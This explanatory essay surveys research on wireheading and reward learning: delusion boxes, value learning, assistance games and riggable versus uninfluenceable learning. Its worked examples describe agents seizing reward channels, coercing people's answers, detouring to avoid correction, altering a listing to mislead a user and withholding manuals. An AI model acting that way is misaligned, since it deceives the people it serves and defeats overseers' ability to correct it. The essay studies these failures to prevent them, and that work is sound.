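# Does a Bayesian reward learner avoid manipulating its feedback, and can it still settle on the wrong goal?

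## Reward, feedback and what a Bayesian learner does with them

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer program, the agent, by scoring its behaviour. The agent acts, which changes its surroundings, and receives a number called the reward. It learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Much of the method's appeal is that the designer only has to score the results, not write down what makes a good chess move or a helpful answer. The scores often come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train language models, people approve or reject a model's answers, or pick the better of two, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers people prefer.

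Human judgements reach the agent through a feedback channel, which runs from the person who looks at the result, through the button or sensor that records the verdict, to the signal itself. It is called the reward channel when the signal is a number to maximise. The agent sees only the channel's output, so the true reward, which is what people value in a state of the world, can differ from the observed reward, which is the signal the agent receives for that state.

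Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that receives 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A moderately capable agent can raise its score only by playing better, but a sufficiently capable one can also alter its sensor to report 1 regardless of the position on the board. Taking control of the feedback channel like this is called wireheading. The name refers to a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner in which a rat pressed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, treats this experiment as the original case.

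### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, formalized the worry by imagining a device, the delusion box, between the world and the agent. The box receives each observation from the world and passes on whatever the agent has programmed it to. At the start it passes everything on unchanged.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has come to believe with probability P that its environment contains such a box, and that it expects an average reward of r̄ if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is then worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that honest work earns the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

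P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work switches by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box, while one that expects 0.9 may not switch until it is about 91% sure. A higher expected reward from honest work delays the switch, but if that reward is below the maximum, the agent will still stop working and start setting its own reward once it is confident enough.

This result applies to an idealised agent that predicts future rewards and plans to collect as many as it can. Reward may shape a program during training without the program ever planning this way, so the result is not enough on its own to predict what any present system will do.

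The problem also affects agents that don't seek reward. Ring and Orseau considered three of these. One has the goal of observing a particular pattern, and it uses the box to produce that pattern. Another tries to predict its next input, and it uses the box to make its inputs predictable. Only the third, which is built to gain as much knowledge as possible, has a lasting reason to leave the box alone, because the box hides the parts of the world that the agent hasn't yet learned about. The agents that use the box all value some property of their inputs, which the box lets them control.

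### Valuing the world instead of the signal

One response is to define the goal over states of the world, as Bill Hibbard proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and Hibbard's agent applies its utility function to its learned model of the world. Such agents are called utility agents. A utility agent for chess assigns 1 to board positions in which it has won. Repainting its sensors does not change the board, so the agent gains nothing from it.

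Hibbard worked through a small example of this idea. The environment has three on–off variables, which follow a repeating pattern but deviate from it about once in a hundred steps. The agent normally sees two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third, which it never sees and must infer. It can also overwrite both of its observations, which amounts to a delusion box. Hibbard proved that the agent never does this, because overwriting the observations would not make its guesses more accurate and would remove information it needs to keep track of the pattern.

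The drawback is that somebody has to specify the utility function. In the example, the designer must know that the environment contains exactly one unobserved variable and that this is the one to match. Everitt and Hutter point out that specification becomes hard when the goal is something like making humans happy, or when the agent's model of the world is a neural network that its designers cannot read. A reinforcement learner doesn't need a specified utility function because it learns what to do from the reward.

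Daniel Dewey's value learning, also from 2011, tries to keep both advantages. A value learner does not start with a fixed utility function. It starts with many candidates, a probability for each, and a rule for revising those probabilities in the light of what it observes. *value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the design with a drone that delivers a sandwich and can take it either to its owner's workplace or to the owner's home. To choose an action a, the agent considers every course of events x that might follow and computes

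V(a) = Σₓ P(x | a) × Σᵤ P(u | x) × u(x).

Here P(x | a) is the probability that the action leads to x, u(x) is how good x is according to candidate u, and P(u | x) is the probability the agent would give that candidate after experiencing x. So the agent judges each possible future by the beliefs about its goal that it would hold in that future. Everitt and Hutter compare agent designs and say that utility agents avoid wireheading and reinforcement learners are easy to control. For value learning they answer "depends" on both points, because the rule that connects observations to candidate goals determines both.

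### Bayes' rule and the conservation of expected evidence

The standard rule for such revisions is Bayes' rule. It has three ingredients:

- The prior, P(h), is the probability of a hypothesis h before the evidence comes in.
- The likelihood, P(e | h), is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence e.
- The posterior, P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e), is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in.

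The term P(e) is the overall probability of the evidence, averaged over all the hypotheses.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that is helping a person build a figure out of blocks and does not know whether the person wants an L or another shape. Two blocks are already stacked. The other shape requires the next block to go at the side. The L allows it at the side or on top, and a person building an L is equally likely to do either. Suppose the robot starts with a prior of 1/2 for each shape, and the person places the block at the side. The likelihood of that move is 1 under the other shape and 1/2 under the L, so its overall probability is 3/4. The robot's posterior for the other shape is therefore (1/2 × 1) / (3/4), or 2/3. If the person had placed the block on top, the posterior for the other shape would have been 0.

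Before the person moves, the robot can work out where its beliefs will end up on average. It gives probability 3/4 to a posterior of 2/3 and probability 1/4 to a posterior of 0, which averages to 1/2, exactly where it started. This always happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007):

Σₑ P(e) × P(h | e) = P(h).

The proof is that each P(e) × P(h | e) is the probability that h and e are both true, so adding these up over every possible e gives the probability of h. A Bayesian can expect to learn something from an experiment but cannot expect, on average, to become more confident of a particular conclusion.

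Possible gains and losses in a hypothesis's probability can differ in size and still cancel out on average. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an analyst who compares the hypothesis that a chance process has even odds with the hypothesis that its odds are unknown. The analyst starts undecided and, after five successes in a row, gives the second hypothesis a probability of 0.84. A sixth success, which has probability 0.80, would raise that to 0.90, while a failure, which has probability 0.20, would lower it to 0.60. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.84.

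Under the rule, an agent that chooses how to gather its evidence has an expected posterior equal to its prior, whichever action it takes. This requires that the hypothesis be about something the action does not change, and that the agent use the same probabilities to predict the evidence and to interpret it.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the point with a fridge. Seeing milk inside is evidence that there is milk, but deciding to look is not. In their example, self-deception would be opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. A person who remembers the picture learns nothing from seeing milk. If they still became more confident that the fridge contained milk, they would break the rule, because they could have predicted that increase before opening the door.

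### Inferring goals from behaviour

The block-building robot learned by inverse reinforcement learning, using what a person did rather than a score. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that observed behaviour serves, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. The usual inverse methods assume that the person acts optimally, or nearly so, and as if no robot were watching.

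That assumption can lead the robot to pursue the wrong goal. In the block-building task, suppose the robot starts more than two-thirds confident that the person wants an L, but the person wants the other shape. The most informative thing the person can do is place the next block at the side, and even that leaves the robot's belief in the true goal below one half. Lazarski and Fisac show that the robot finishes the L whatever the person does.

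Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recast the problem as a two-player game between a human and a robot, now called an assistance game. The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a parameter θ, which determines what the human values. Both players know the probabilities of the draw, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both observe the state s and each other's actions, aᴴ for the human and aᴿ for the robot, and both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Each tries to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The robot does not need to observe the reward's value, and it learns about θ by watching the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ.

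Because the human and the robot in the game share one reward, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that it is good for the human to have coffee. Simple imitation could instead lead it to want coffee for itself. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In one example, the human can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot can then make either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. A person who very slightly prefers paperclips would, working alone, make two paperclips, and a robot that took this as a strong preference would make ninety more. But the person would be better off with fifty of each, which is worth about 50 to them, compared with about 45 for ninety paperclips. They can signal this by making one paperclip and one staple, which they value almost as much as two paperclips.

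Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, built his book *Human Compatible* on the same idea. Rohin Shah summarises the book as three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it begins uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. For a long time, researchers could solve only tiny games, with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) addressed a building task with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

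### Tampering with the sensor and manipulating the person

The delusion box is equipment, but the feedback channel also includes a person, whom an agent can manipulate. A chess agent might rewire the line that carries the judge's verdict, or it might deceive, flatter or threaten the judge into reporting a win. Rewiring makes the observed reward differ from the verdict, while manipulating the judge corrupts the verdict itself.

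Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, has drawn a related distinction between an easy and a hard problem of wireheading. The easy problem arises when designers already have a function that computes how good an outcome is. An agent that tries to maximise the function's output will rewrite the function if it can. The remedy is to have the agent evaluate possible futures with its current function, since rewriting the function does not itself raise a future's score under the current one.

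The hard problem arises when nobody has such a function and the agent must learn its goal from human judgement. The agent should then try to satisfy a person without gaining anything by making that person easier to satisfy, and Demski saw no equally clean way to achieve this. The hard problem can involve sensors as well as people, since a doctored sensor can also mislead an agent that is still learning its goal.

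One proposal for the hard problem is to have the agent treat feedback as evidence about an unknown goal and update on it by Bayes' rule. Views differ on whether this removes the agent's motive to manipulate the feedback, and whether the agent can still settle on the wrong goal. One view is that the motive disappears, because an agent that wants to find out what people value gains nothing by falsifying its own evidence. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) put forward an early version of a second view, that the motive returns if the learning process is riggable, meaning that the agent's own choices can shift the conclusion it expects to reach. A third view is that even an honest Bayesian learner may come to accept the channel hypothesis, that people want the signal itself to be high, and manipulate its feedback for that reason.

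## The view that treating feedback as evidence removes the motive to control it

Stuart Russell gave the best-known argument for this view in *Human Compatible* (2019). He starts with AlphaGo, the program that beat the leading human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo receives +1 for a win. It cannot wirehead, because it can only place stones on a simulated board, and nothing that happens there affects the code that computes the reward. Russell expects this barrier to fail for a much more capable version. Such a program could work out that it runs on a computer and that other beings exist outside the board. It could then learn to communicate with them through patterns of stones and persuade them to set its reward to +1 permanently. If people supply the reward themselves, the program only has to get them to give high scores.

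Russell attributes wireheading to a confusion between reward signals and actual rewards, which standard reinforcement learning theory treats as the same thing. An assistance game separates them. The agent can't observe the actual reward as it accumulates, and the signal "reports on (rather than constitutes) reward accumulation". An agent that seizes the signal therefore gains no reward and "simply loses information", because it can't learn from a signal it sets itself whether its actions are doing any good. Russell concludes that a rational learner designed around this distinction has an incentive to avoid every kind of wireheading.

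The argument applies to a human judge as well as to a sensor. If a chess agent flatters the judge into reporting a win, the flattery doesn't win the game, and the agent can no longer use the report to find out whether it won. But the argument holds only if the agent wants that information and seizing the signal destroys it.

### Why the agent wants to be corrected

Some agents that learn their goals from people have an incentive to stop learning. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described one in a post on the website Arbital. A robot has to deliver an item and is 60% confident that the user wants it at home and 40% that they want it at the office. Delivering it to the right place is worth 1, and to the wrong place 0. The robot adopts the goal that best explains what it has seen so far, home delivery, and sets off. One route passes a restaurant where the user is having lunch, and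 the user would correct the robot if they saw it going the wrong way.

Christiano pointed out that this robot will take a detour to avoid the user. It evaluates every plan by its current best guess, which is that home is the correct destination. Avoiding the user is therefore worth 1, while passing the restaurant is worth only 0.6, because there is a 40% chance that the user will redirect the robot to the office. The robot would accept a detour that loses up to 0.4 to avoid being corrected.

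One remedy is to treat what the user values as an ordinary question of fact. The robot's goal is then to deliver the item wherever the user wants it, and that goal stays the same even if the robot's beliefs about the location change. Christiano followed Dewey's value learning and scored outcomes by the robot's posterior given all its observations, including future ones. Avoiding the user is now worth 0.6 and passing the restaurant is worth 1, so the robot would give up as much as 0.4 to meet the user. If only past observations counted, the robot would go back to avoiding the user.

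Christiano also described a different remedy, in which the robot learns that people disapprove of robots that dodge them and treats that disapproval as an instruction. He found the Bayesian remedy more intuitively attractive, but noted that it becomes more complicated, and philosophically much subtler, when the robot cannot compute the posterior.

### Christiano's dilemma

In September 2016, Armstrong argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that assistance games do not remove the agent's motive to manipulate people. If the agent models people as perfectly rational and can predict and manipulate what they do, Armstrong thought, it could force a person to confirm whichever goal is easiest to achieve.

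Christiano replied in the discussion under the post. He imagined designers who wrongly build in the assumption that people are perfectly reliable, so that anyone who claims to like death really does like it. He also supposed that the agent could easily make a person claim this, and that death would be easier to bring about than whatever the person really wants. Even so, he argued, the agent has no reason to extract the claim:

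- If the agent takes the coerced answer at face value, it does not recognise that its own action produced the answer. In its model, the answer depends only on what the person likes. When it makes plans, it therefore sees no way of changing the answer and no point in trying.
- If the agent does recognise that its action produced the answer, it knows that the person would have given the same answer whatever they liked. The answer is then not evidence of anything, and the agent gains nothing by obtaining it.

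To manipulate its feedback, an agent would have to understand its influence well enough to use it, but not well enough to discount the resulting feedback. Christiano wrote that he "literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior".

Bayes' rule shows why. After the agent takes an action a and hears "yes", the odds that the person likes something are

prior odds × P(yes | likes it, a) / P(yes | dislikes it, a).

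An action that guarantees a "yes" raises both of these probabilities to 1, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Like the conservation of expected evidence, this argument requires the agent to use the same probabilities to predict the answer and to interpret it.

Christiano allowed two exceptions. One is an agent whose designers directly specify what it should conclude from each observation, without modelling how people's preferences lead to their behaviour. Armstrong illustrated this by changing the delivery robot example. Suppose that going to the office takes more energy, and that the designers define "the user wants home delivery" as "the user says home delivery when asked". The robot will then force the user to say "home delivery" if it can. It has no reason to discount the forced words, because the designers have made them part of the goal instead of evidence about something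 else.

The other exception is a model in which the agent's actions can cause the person's preferences. Such an agent can give someone a new craving that is easy to satisfy. It then does not need to elicit a false answer, because the person really does want the thing by the time the agent asks.

Christiano thought that designers would do neither. They would normally model a person's words as effects of underlying preferences, and assume that those preferences were settled before the agent first acted. Under that assumption, expected evidence is conserved for every sequence of actions. In the same discussion, he called such a model very difficult to build and said he was sceptical that anyone would manage it. But he claimed that an agent with such a model has no motive to manipulate its evidence, even if the model is badly wrong about people.

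### A worked example

The researcher Jessica Taylor gave a numerical example of the argument in the same discussion. An agent believes there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Receiving heroin is worth +5 if the person likes it and −5 if they don't, and not receiving it is worth 0. The person later says whether they like heroin, even if they never received any, and the agent expects the answer to be right 80% of the time.

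Giving the drug unasked is worth

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1,

so the agent does better to withhold it. Armstrong's worry was that the agent would give it anyway, in order to get a "yes" that justified the decision. But the agent expects a "yes" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Its posterior that the person likes heroin would be 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73, after a "yes", and 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.14, after a "no". Weighted by the chance of each answer, these average back to 0.40. Since the agent expects the same answers whether or not it gives the drug, it would lose 1 and learn nothing extra.

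Taylor acknowledged that this agent is mistaken about people. Someone who has just received heroin may well ask for more, but the agent thinks they will probably say they dislike it. If it had already given the drug, it would hear "yes", become 73% confident that the person likes it, and want to continue. It does not foresee this, so the prospect gives it no reason to start. The agent's ignorance removes only this motive, and would not protect a person who had received the drug for some other reason.

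Suppose, using the same numbers, that the agent asks first, gets an honest answer, and gives the drug only after a "yes". Out of every 100 such people, it expects 32 to like heroin and say so, and 12 to dislike it but say "yes" by mistake. This plan is worth 0.32 × 5 − 0.12 × 5 = 1 on average, compared with 0 for never giving the drug. If the agent forces the answer instead, it learns nothing, so its best option is to withhold the drug and get 0. Forcing the answer therefore lowers its expected value by 1, which is the loss Russell described.

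### Why altering a signal does not make it more informative

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, covers partial tampering as well. Let θ be what the person values, Y the honest signal, and Z an altered signal that someone produces from Y without any further access to θ. Then

I(θ; Z) ≤ I(θ; Y),

where I(θ; Y) is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about θ. No alteration of the signal can tell the agent more about θ than the original did.

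A closely related result concerns how much a signal is worth to an agent making a decision. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is at most as informative as a second if somebody who does not know the state of the world could generate the first from the second. If an altered signal is at most as informative as the original in this sense, an agent with the original could generate the altered version itself and act exactly as it would have acted on that version. The original is therefore worth at least as much to the agent, whatever it has to decide.

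Taylor's example can also illustrate this. Suppose a device sometimes forces a "yes" at random, and the agent knows how often but sees only the answer.

| How often the device forces a "yes" | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" | Information in the answer | Value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.27 bits | 1 |
| Half the time | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.09 bits | 0 |
| Always | 0.40 | No such answer | 0 bits | 0 |

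At the halfway point, the answer still carries some information but has no practical value. A "yes" leaves the agent thinking the two hypotheses are equally likely, so giving the drug is worth no more than withholding it.

Even an honest signal can be worthless to an agent. If the prior in the example were 10%, an honest "yes" would raise it only to about 31%, and the agent would withhold the drug whatever the answer. Corrupting the answer would then neither help nor harm the agent by itself, so the agent would have no reason to protect the channel if some other plan happened to damage it. Russell's incentive to avoid wireheading therefore lasts only as long as the signal could change what the agent does.

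The inequality also allows for improving a signal at its source, for example by repairing a sensor or showing a person more of the relevant facts. Emmons and colleagues give an example in which this helps the human. An assistant tries to install software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does not run it. If the assistant switches logging on, the human can run the experiment only after a success, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, even though this reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where earlier work had found an incentive to hide error messages.

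### When a helpful agent still interferes

An agent that wants information may sometimes deceive people to get it. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a person chooses between two computers in a shared cluster. They care a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only slightly about the brand of an ordinary processor. Both available machines have ordinary processors, so a choice based on an accurate listing would reveal only the slight preference. The assistant can alter the listing so that one machine appears to have graphics processors. It then observes which machine the person picks and uses that choice when it later has to pick a machine for them.

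The assistant has changed the question the person is answering, not scrambled their answer, so this does not violate the data processing inequality. It does count against the broader idea that an agent that values honest evidence will not interfere with the feedback channel, because the assistant shares the person's goals and still has a reason to mislead them. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant has no need to interfere if the two can communicate freely in both directions. In this example, the need also disappears if the person uses their choices as a code for what they want, but few people would give up their preferred machine to send a signal.

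They found that human error can create another incentive to withhold information. Suppose that a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The person is more likely to make a mistake when the options are close in value. The standard formula makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e raised to the power of its expected value. With a full manual that gives the exact values, the average result is about 3.86. With a short summary that identifies only the better setting, it is about 3.93, because the person values that setting at its average of 4 and rarely chooses the wrong one. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual, which gives it a benevolent motive to control what the person sees.

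### Shah's argument about optimal policies

In a 2020 exchange with Armstrong, Rohin Shah put the case in a more general form. With the human's way of behaving held constant, the value of a policy π for the agent in an assistance game is

J(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) × E[total reward under θ | π, θ].

The agent cannot change the prior P(θ), since the game fixes θ at the start, and each term counts reward under the true θ, whatever the agent comes to believe. In Taylor's example, a policy of forcing a "yes" and then giving heroin still scores −1, because 60% of the weight is on the person disliking it. Shah concluded that an optimal policy must behave like a Bayesian's and conserve expected evidence, so it cannot rig the learning process relative to the game's prior. He distinguished this from training an agent to score well under whatever posterior a fixed updating rule produces, which would give the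 agent a reason to steer that posterior.

In 2025, *AssistanceZero* restated the argument that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward and not on human feedback. In that project's building game, the computer picks a goal structure and scores each block by whether it brings the building closer to that goal, so an assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated human into seeing progress. The paper proposes a similar arrangement for language models, in which one model plays a user with a described task and another, which has the description, judges whether the assistant completed it. For programming tasks, the reward could come from tests that the user cannot see, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user had missed.

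All of these arrangements depend on having a record of the goal during training. When a second model judges the work, the assistant might learn to fool that feedback channel, so *AssistanceZero* claims only that there would be less incentive for deception. A change to the reward can also easily bring back a bad incentive. In the building game, the researchers tried to make learning easier by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They noted that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

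Shah claimed only that someone who has an optimal policy for an assistance game need not worry about rigging relative to the prior in that game. He did not think that writing down such a game guarantees safety. If the prior is bad, or if the game assumes the wrong link between preferences and behaviour, the optimal policy may do serious harm without rigging anything.

His own example also involved heroin. Suppose the game assumes that people choose what they value, apart from random errors. The agent might give someone the drug to find out whether they like it, and keep supplying it when they ask for more. If people can give an informative answer only after trying the drug, then with Taylor's numbers the first dose loses 1 and each later decision based on the answer gains 1 on average. The experiment is worthwhile if at least two such decisions lie ahead. It also conserves expected evidence,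 so it is honest by the Bayesian standard, though this may make little difference to the person who receives the drug. Armstrong replied that a capable agent would foresee the requests, and that people are not rational in the way such games assume.

In a summary of *Human Compatible*, Rohin Shah wrote that a model relating preferences to behaviour sounded extremely hard to get completely right. He thought people might be able to correct its mistakes as they came up, since an agent that is unsure of the reward is more willing to let people shut it down. But he wasn't sure this would be enough.

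Shah also accepted that the game's reward must stay fixed throughout an episode, whereas real people acquire new tastes and change their minds. He said that assistance games do not come close to addressing this. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) partly relaxes this assumption by allowing a person's preferences to change between rounds, but the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before the game begins. It also proves fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance in the adaptive setting, where the sequence need not be fixed in advance.

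## The view that the motive returns if the agent can influence what it learns

Armstrong accepts that an agent cannot rig its learning if its prior and its updates concern things beyond its influence, but he objects that many designs only appear to meet this condition. In a comment under his post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020), he described an agent that starts with even odds on whether people want cake or death, and then updates "according to what the programmer says". The agent looks Bayesian because it has a prior and an updating rule, but Armstrong called the rule "entirely riggable". The agent does best by extracting whichever answer is easier to satisfy, like the delivery robot that would force its user to say "home delivery".

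The programmer's answer is a future event that the agent can cause. Armstrong's *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020) compares this to a coin that someone flips and leaves on a rock. An observer will visit the coin in an hour and wants to know which side will be up in two hours. The observer gives each side a probability of 1/2, then updates on what the visit reveals. This seems like ordinary learning if the observer can only look at the coin. If the observer may also turn it over, they can choose the answer, even though the updating rule is the same.

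Shah agrees about rules of this kind. In the Alignment Newsletter of May 2020, he imagined a robot with a fixed rule that if Alice eats a fruit, it should conclude that she likes it. The robot finds apples easier to grip than bananas, so it throws the bananas away, and Alice eats an apple. In this example she really does prefer apples, but the robot would have had the same reason to make itself conclude that she likes them if she didn't. Shah traced the problem to training the part of the system that acts while leaving the updating rule as it is. In his exchange with Armstrong under *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, he distinguished this design from assistance games and accepted that its best policy is to rig its own estimates.

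On both accounts, then, some apparently Bayesian designs are safe from rigging and others are not. A test is still needed to tell them apart.

### What counts as a learning process

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) proposed two such tests in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. "Online" here means that the agent learns its goal while pursuing it.

The agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each. The complete record of actions and observations is a history, h. An environment, μ, determines how likely each observation is, given what has happened so far, and the agent has a prior over environments. A reward function, R, assigns a number to every complete history. A reward-learning process is any rule that gives the probability of each reward function once the history is complete:

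P(R | h).

This definition is very broad. It even covers an agent that writes down a goal and then reads it back. The value of a policy π is the reward the agent expects according to whatever it ends up learning:

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h).

The agent's actions affect this value by changing how well the history scores under a given reward function and how much weight each reward function gets. In Shah's assistance game, the weights come from the prior and the agent can't change them.

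Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is easier to satisfy, so the banker reward function, R_B, gives a reward of 10, and the doctor reward function, R_D, gives 1. The child can ask either parent and hear either answer, so there are four possible histories.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

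After a history h, the agent may still be unsure of its goal. Its average reward function is

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) × R.

A learning process is unriggable if, from any point g in the history onwards, the expected value of this average,

Σₕ P(h | g, π) × e(h),

is the same for every policy π. The agent may be able to choose how much it learns, but it can't push the expected conclusion in any direction. For the child, this means that the chance of ending up with the banker goal must not depend on which parent it asks. The condition is the conservation of expected evidence, applied to goals.

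A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule P(R | μ), which links environments to reward functions, satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

for every reward function and history. Here the environment settles which goal is correct, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. This is what people usually have in mind when they talk about learning a fact.

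Whether the child's rule passes either test depends on what the child believes about its parents beforehand:

| The child's prior | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | The learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
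| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the world, and asking either one reveals it. If the child is already certain what each parent will say, and the answers differ, it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask and learns nothing from the answer.

The case of four equally likely combinations is less obvious, because each parent has an even chance of saying "banker" and the child can't change the odds by choosing whom to ask. But the child can't be learning a fact about the world. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of the banker goal while still thinking it may be in this world, so banker must be the correct goal here. By the same reasoning, a child who asks the father becomes certain of the doctor goal, so doctor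 must be the correct goal in the same world, which is a contradiction.

In a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey suggested that uninfluenceable learning is like a treatment that has no effect on any individual, while unriggable learning is like one that has no effect on average, even if it helps some people and harms others. The child's choice of parent decides its career in the worlds where the parents disagree, but the effects cancel out across those worlds.

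A careful learning process can fail these tests, and an uninfluenceable one can still teach the agent the wrong thing. *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An agent that asks a guard at random and adopts the answer is learning a fact about what that guard would say, even though the guard may be the liar. An agent that works out which guard is truthful before asking seems more sensible, but it can manipulate what it learns. If it discovers that the truthful guard will probably say "cake" and that "death" would be an easier goal, it can put off asking forever, or take control of the guard and force the other answer.

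### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable process can lead the agent to take an action that is worse under every goal it is considering. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother now lowers the reward by 1, whichever goal is correct.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the banker goal | 9 | 10 |
| Score under the doctor goal | 0 | 1 |

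Asking the father is better by 1 in both rows. But the child asks the mother, because that makes the banker goal count and earns 9, while asking the father makes the doctor goal count and earns 1.

A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* described a similar case. If an agent gives someone heroin, it sees their ecstasy and adopts a goal under which giving the drug is worth 5 and asking first is worth 7. If it asks first, the person refuses, and it adopts a goal under which giving the drug is worth −1 and asking first is worth 1. Asking first is better under either goal, but the agent gives the drug because it compares the 5 from giving it with the 1 from asking. The commenter wondered whether the agent could choose each action by its current estimate of the goal and update afterwards. Armstrong replied that the estimate depends on the agent's actions.

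Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never takes a sure loss of this kind. Its expected reward function is the same whatever it does, so a plan that is sure to do better under every candidate reward function also does better under their average. They also proved that a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy takes such a loss. Relabelling keeps the learning rule but changes which goals it selects. Whether a riggable learner sacrifices reward therefore depends on how much reward its goals give for each outcome.

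This counts as a fault only if the loss is certain. Suppose an agent finds out which of two equally likely goals is correct and then pursues it, which raises that goal's score by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, compared with doing nothing. Averaged over both possibilities, each goal's score falls by half a point. The agent should still go ahead, because a goal's score falls only when it is not the goal people want.

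### Reversing the goal without rigging it

Passing the unriggable test doesn't rule out manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin flip decides whether it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins, or plays black and gets a reward of 1 if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins.

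The agent has an even chance of each reward function whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still makes the swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. As a result, it does the exact opposite of what its designers wanted.

Shah gave a more everyday version in the Alignment Newsletter. A student doesn't know which of her projects are hard, and she persuades her teacher to set early deadlines for the easy ones and late deadlines for the hard ones. The mix of early and late deadlines stays the same, so she hasn't rigged it, but she has still arranged each deadline to suit her. In both cases, the manipulation changes which goal goes with which situation without changing the average.

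### Why the two properties nearly coincide

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Averaging the definition of an uninfluenceable process over the histories that a policy might produce gives

Σₕ P(h | π) × Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ).

The agent's beliefs about its environment conserve expected evidence, so its posterior beliefs on average equal its prior, P(μ). This prior does not depend on the agent's policy, so the agent can't change the average.

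Armstrong and colleagues proved a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can build an uninfluenceable process that matches it in the probability of every observation and in the average reward function after every history, though this may require a larger set of environments. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

The proof works because the construction can assign a reward function to each deterministic environment, meaning a complete list of how the world would respond to every sequence of actions, but has to reproduce only one average reward function for each history. There are usually far more of these environments than histories, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the reward functions. The construction would fail only if two policies led to different goals on average, because no fact independent of the policy could produce that difference. In an unriggable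 process, all policies lead to the same goal on average.

The resulting goals can be strange. For the child who thinks all four combinations equally likely, one solution assigns these reward functions:

- If both parents would say "banker", the goal is 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D.
- If both would say "doctor", the goal is 1.5 R_D − 0.5 R_B.
- If they would disagree, the goal is an equal mix of the two.

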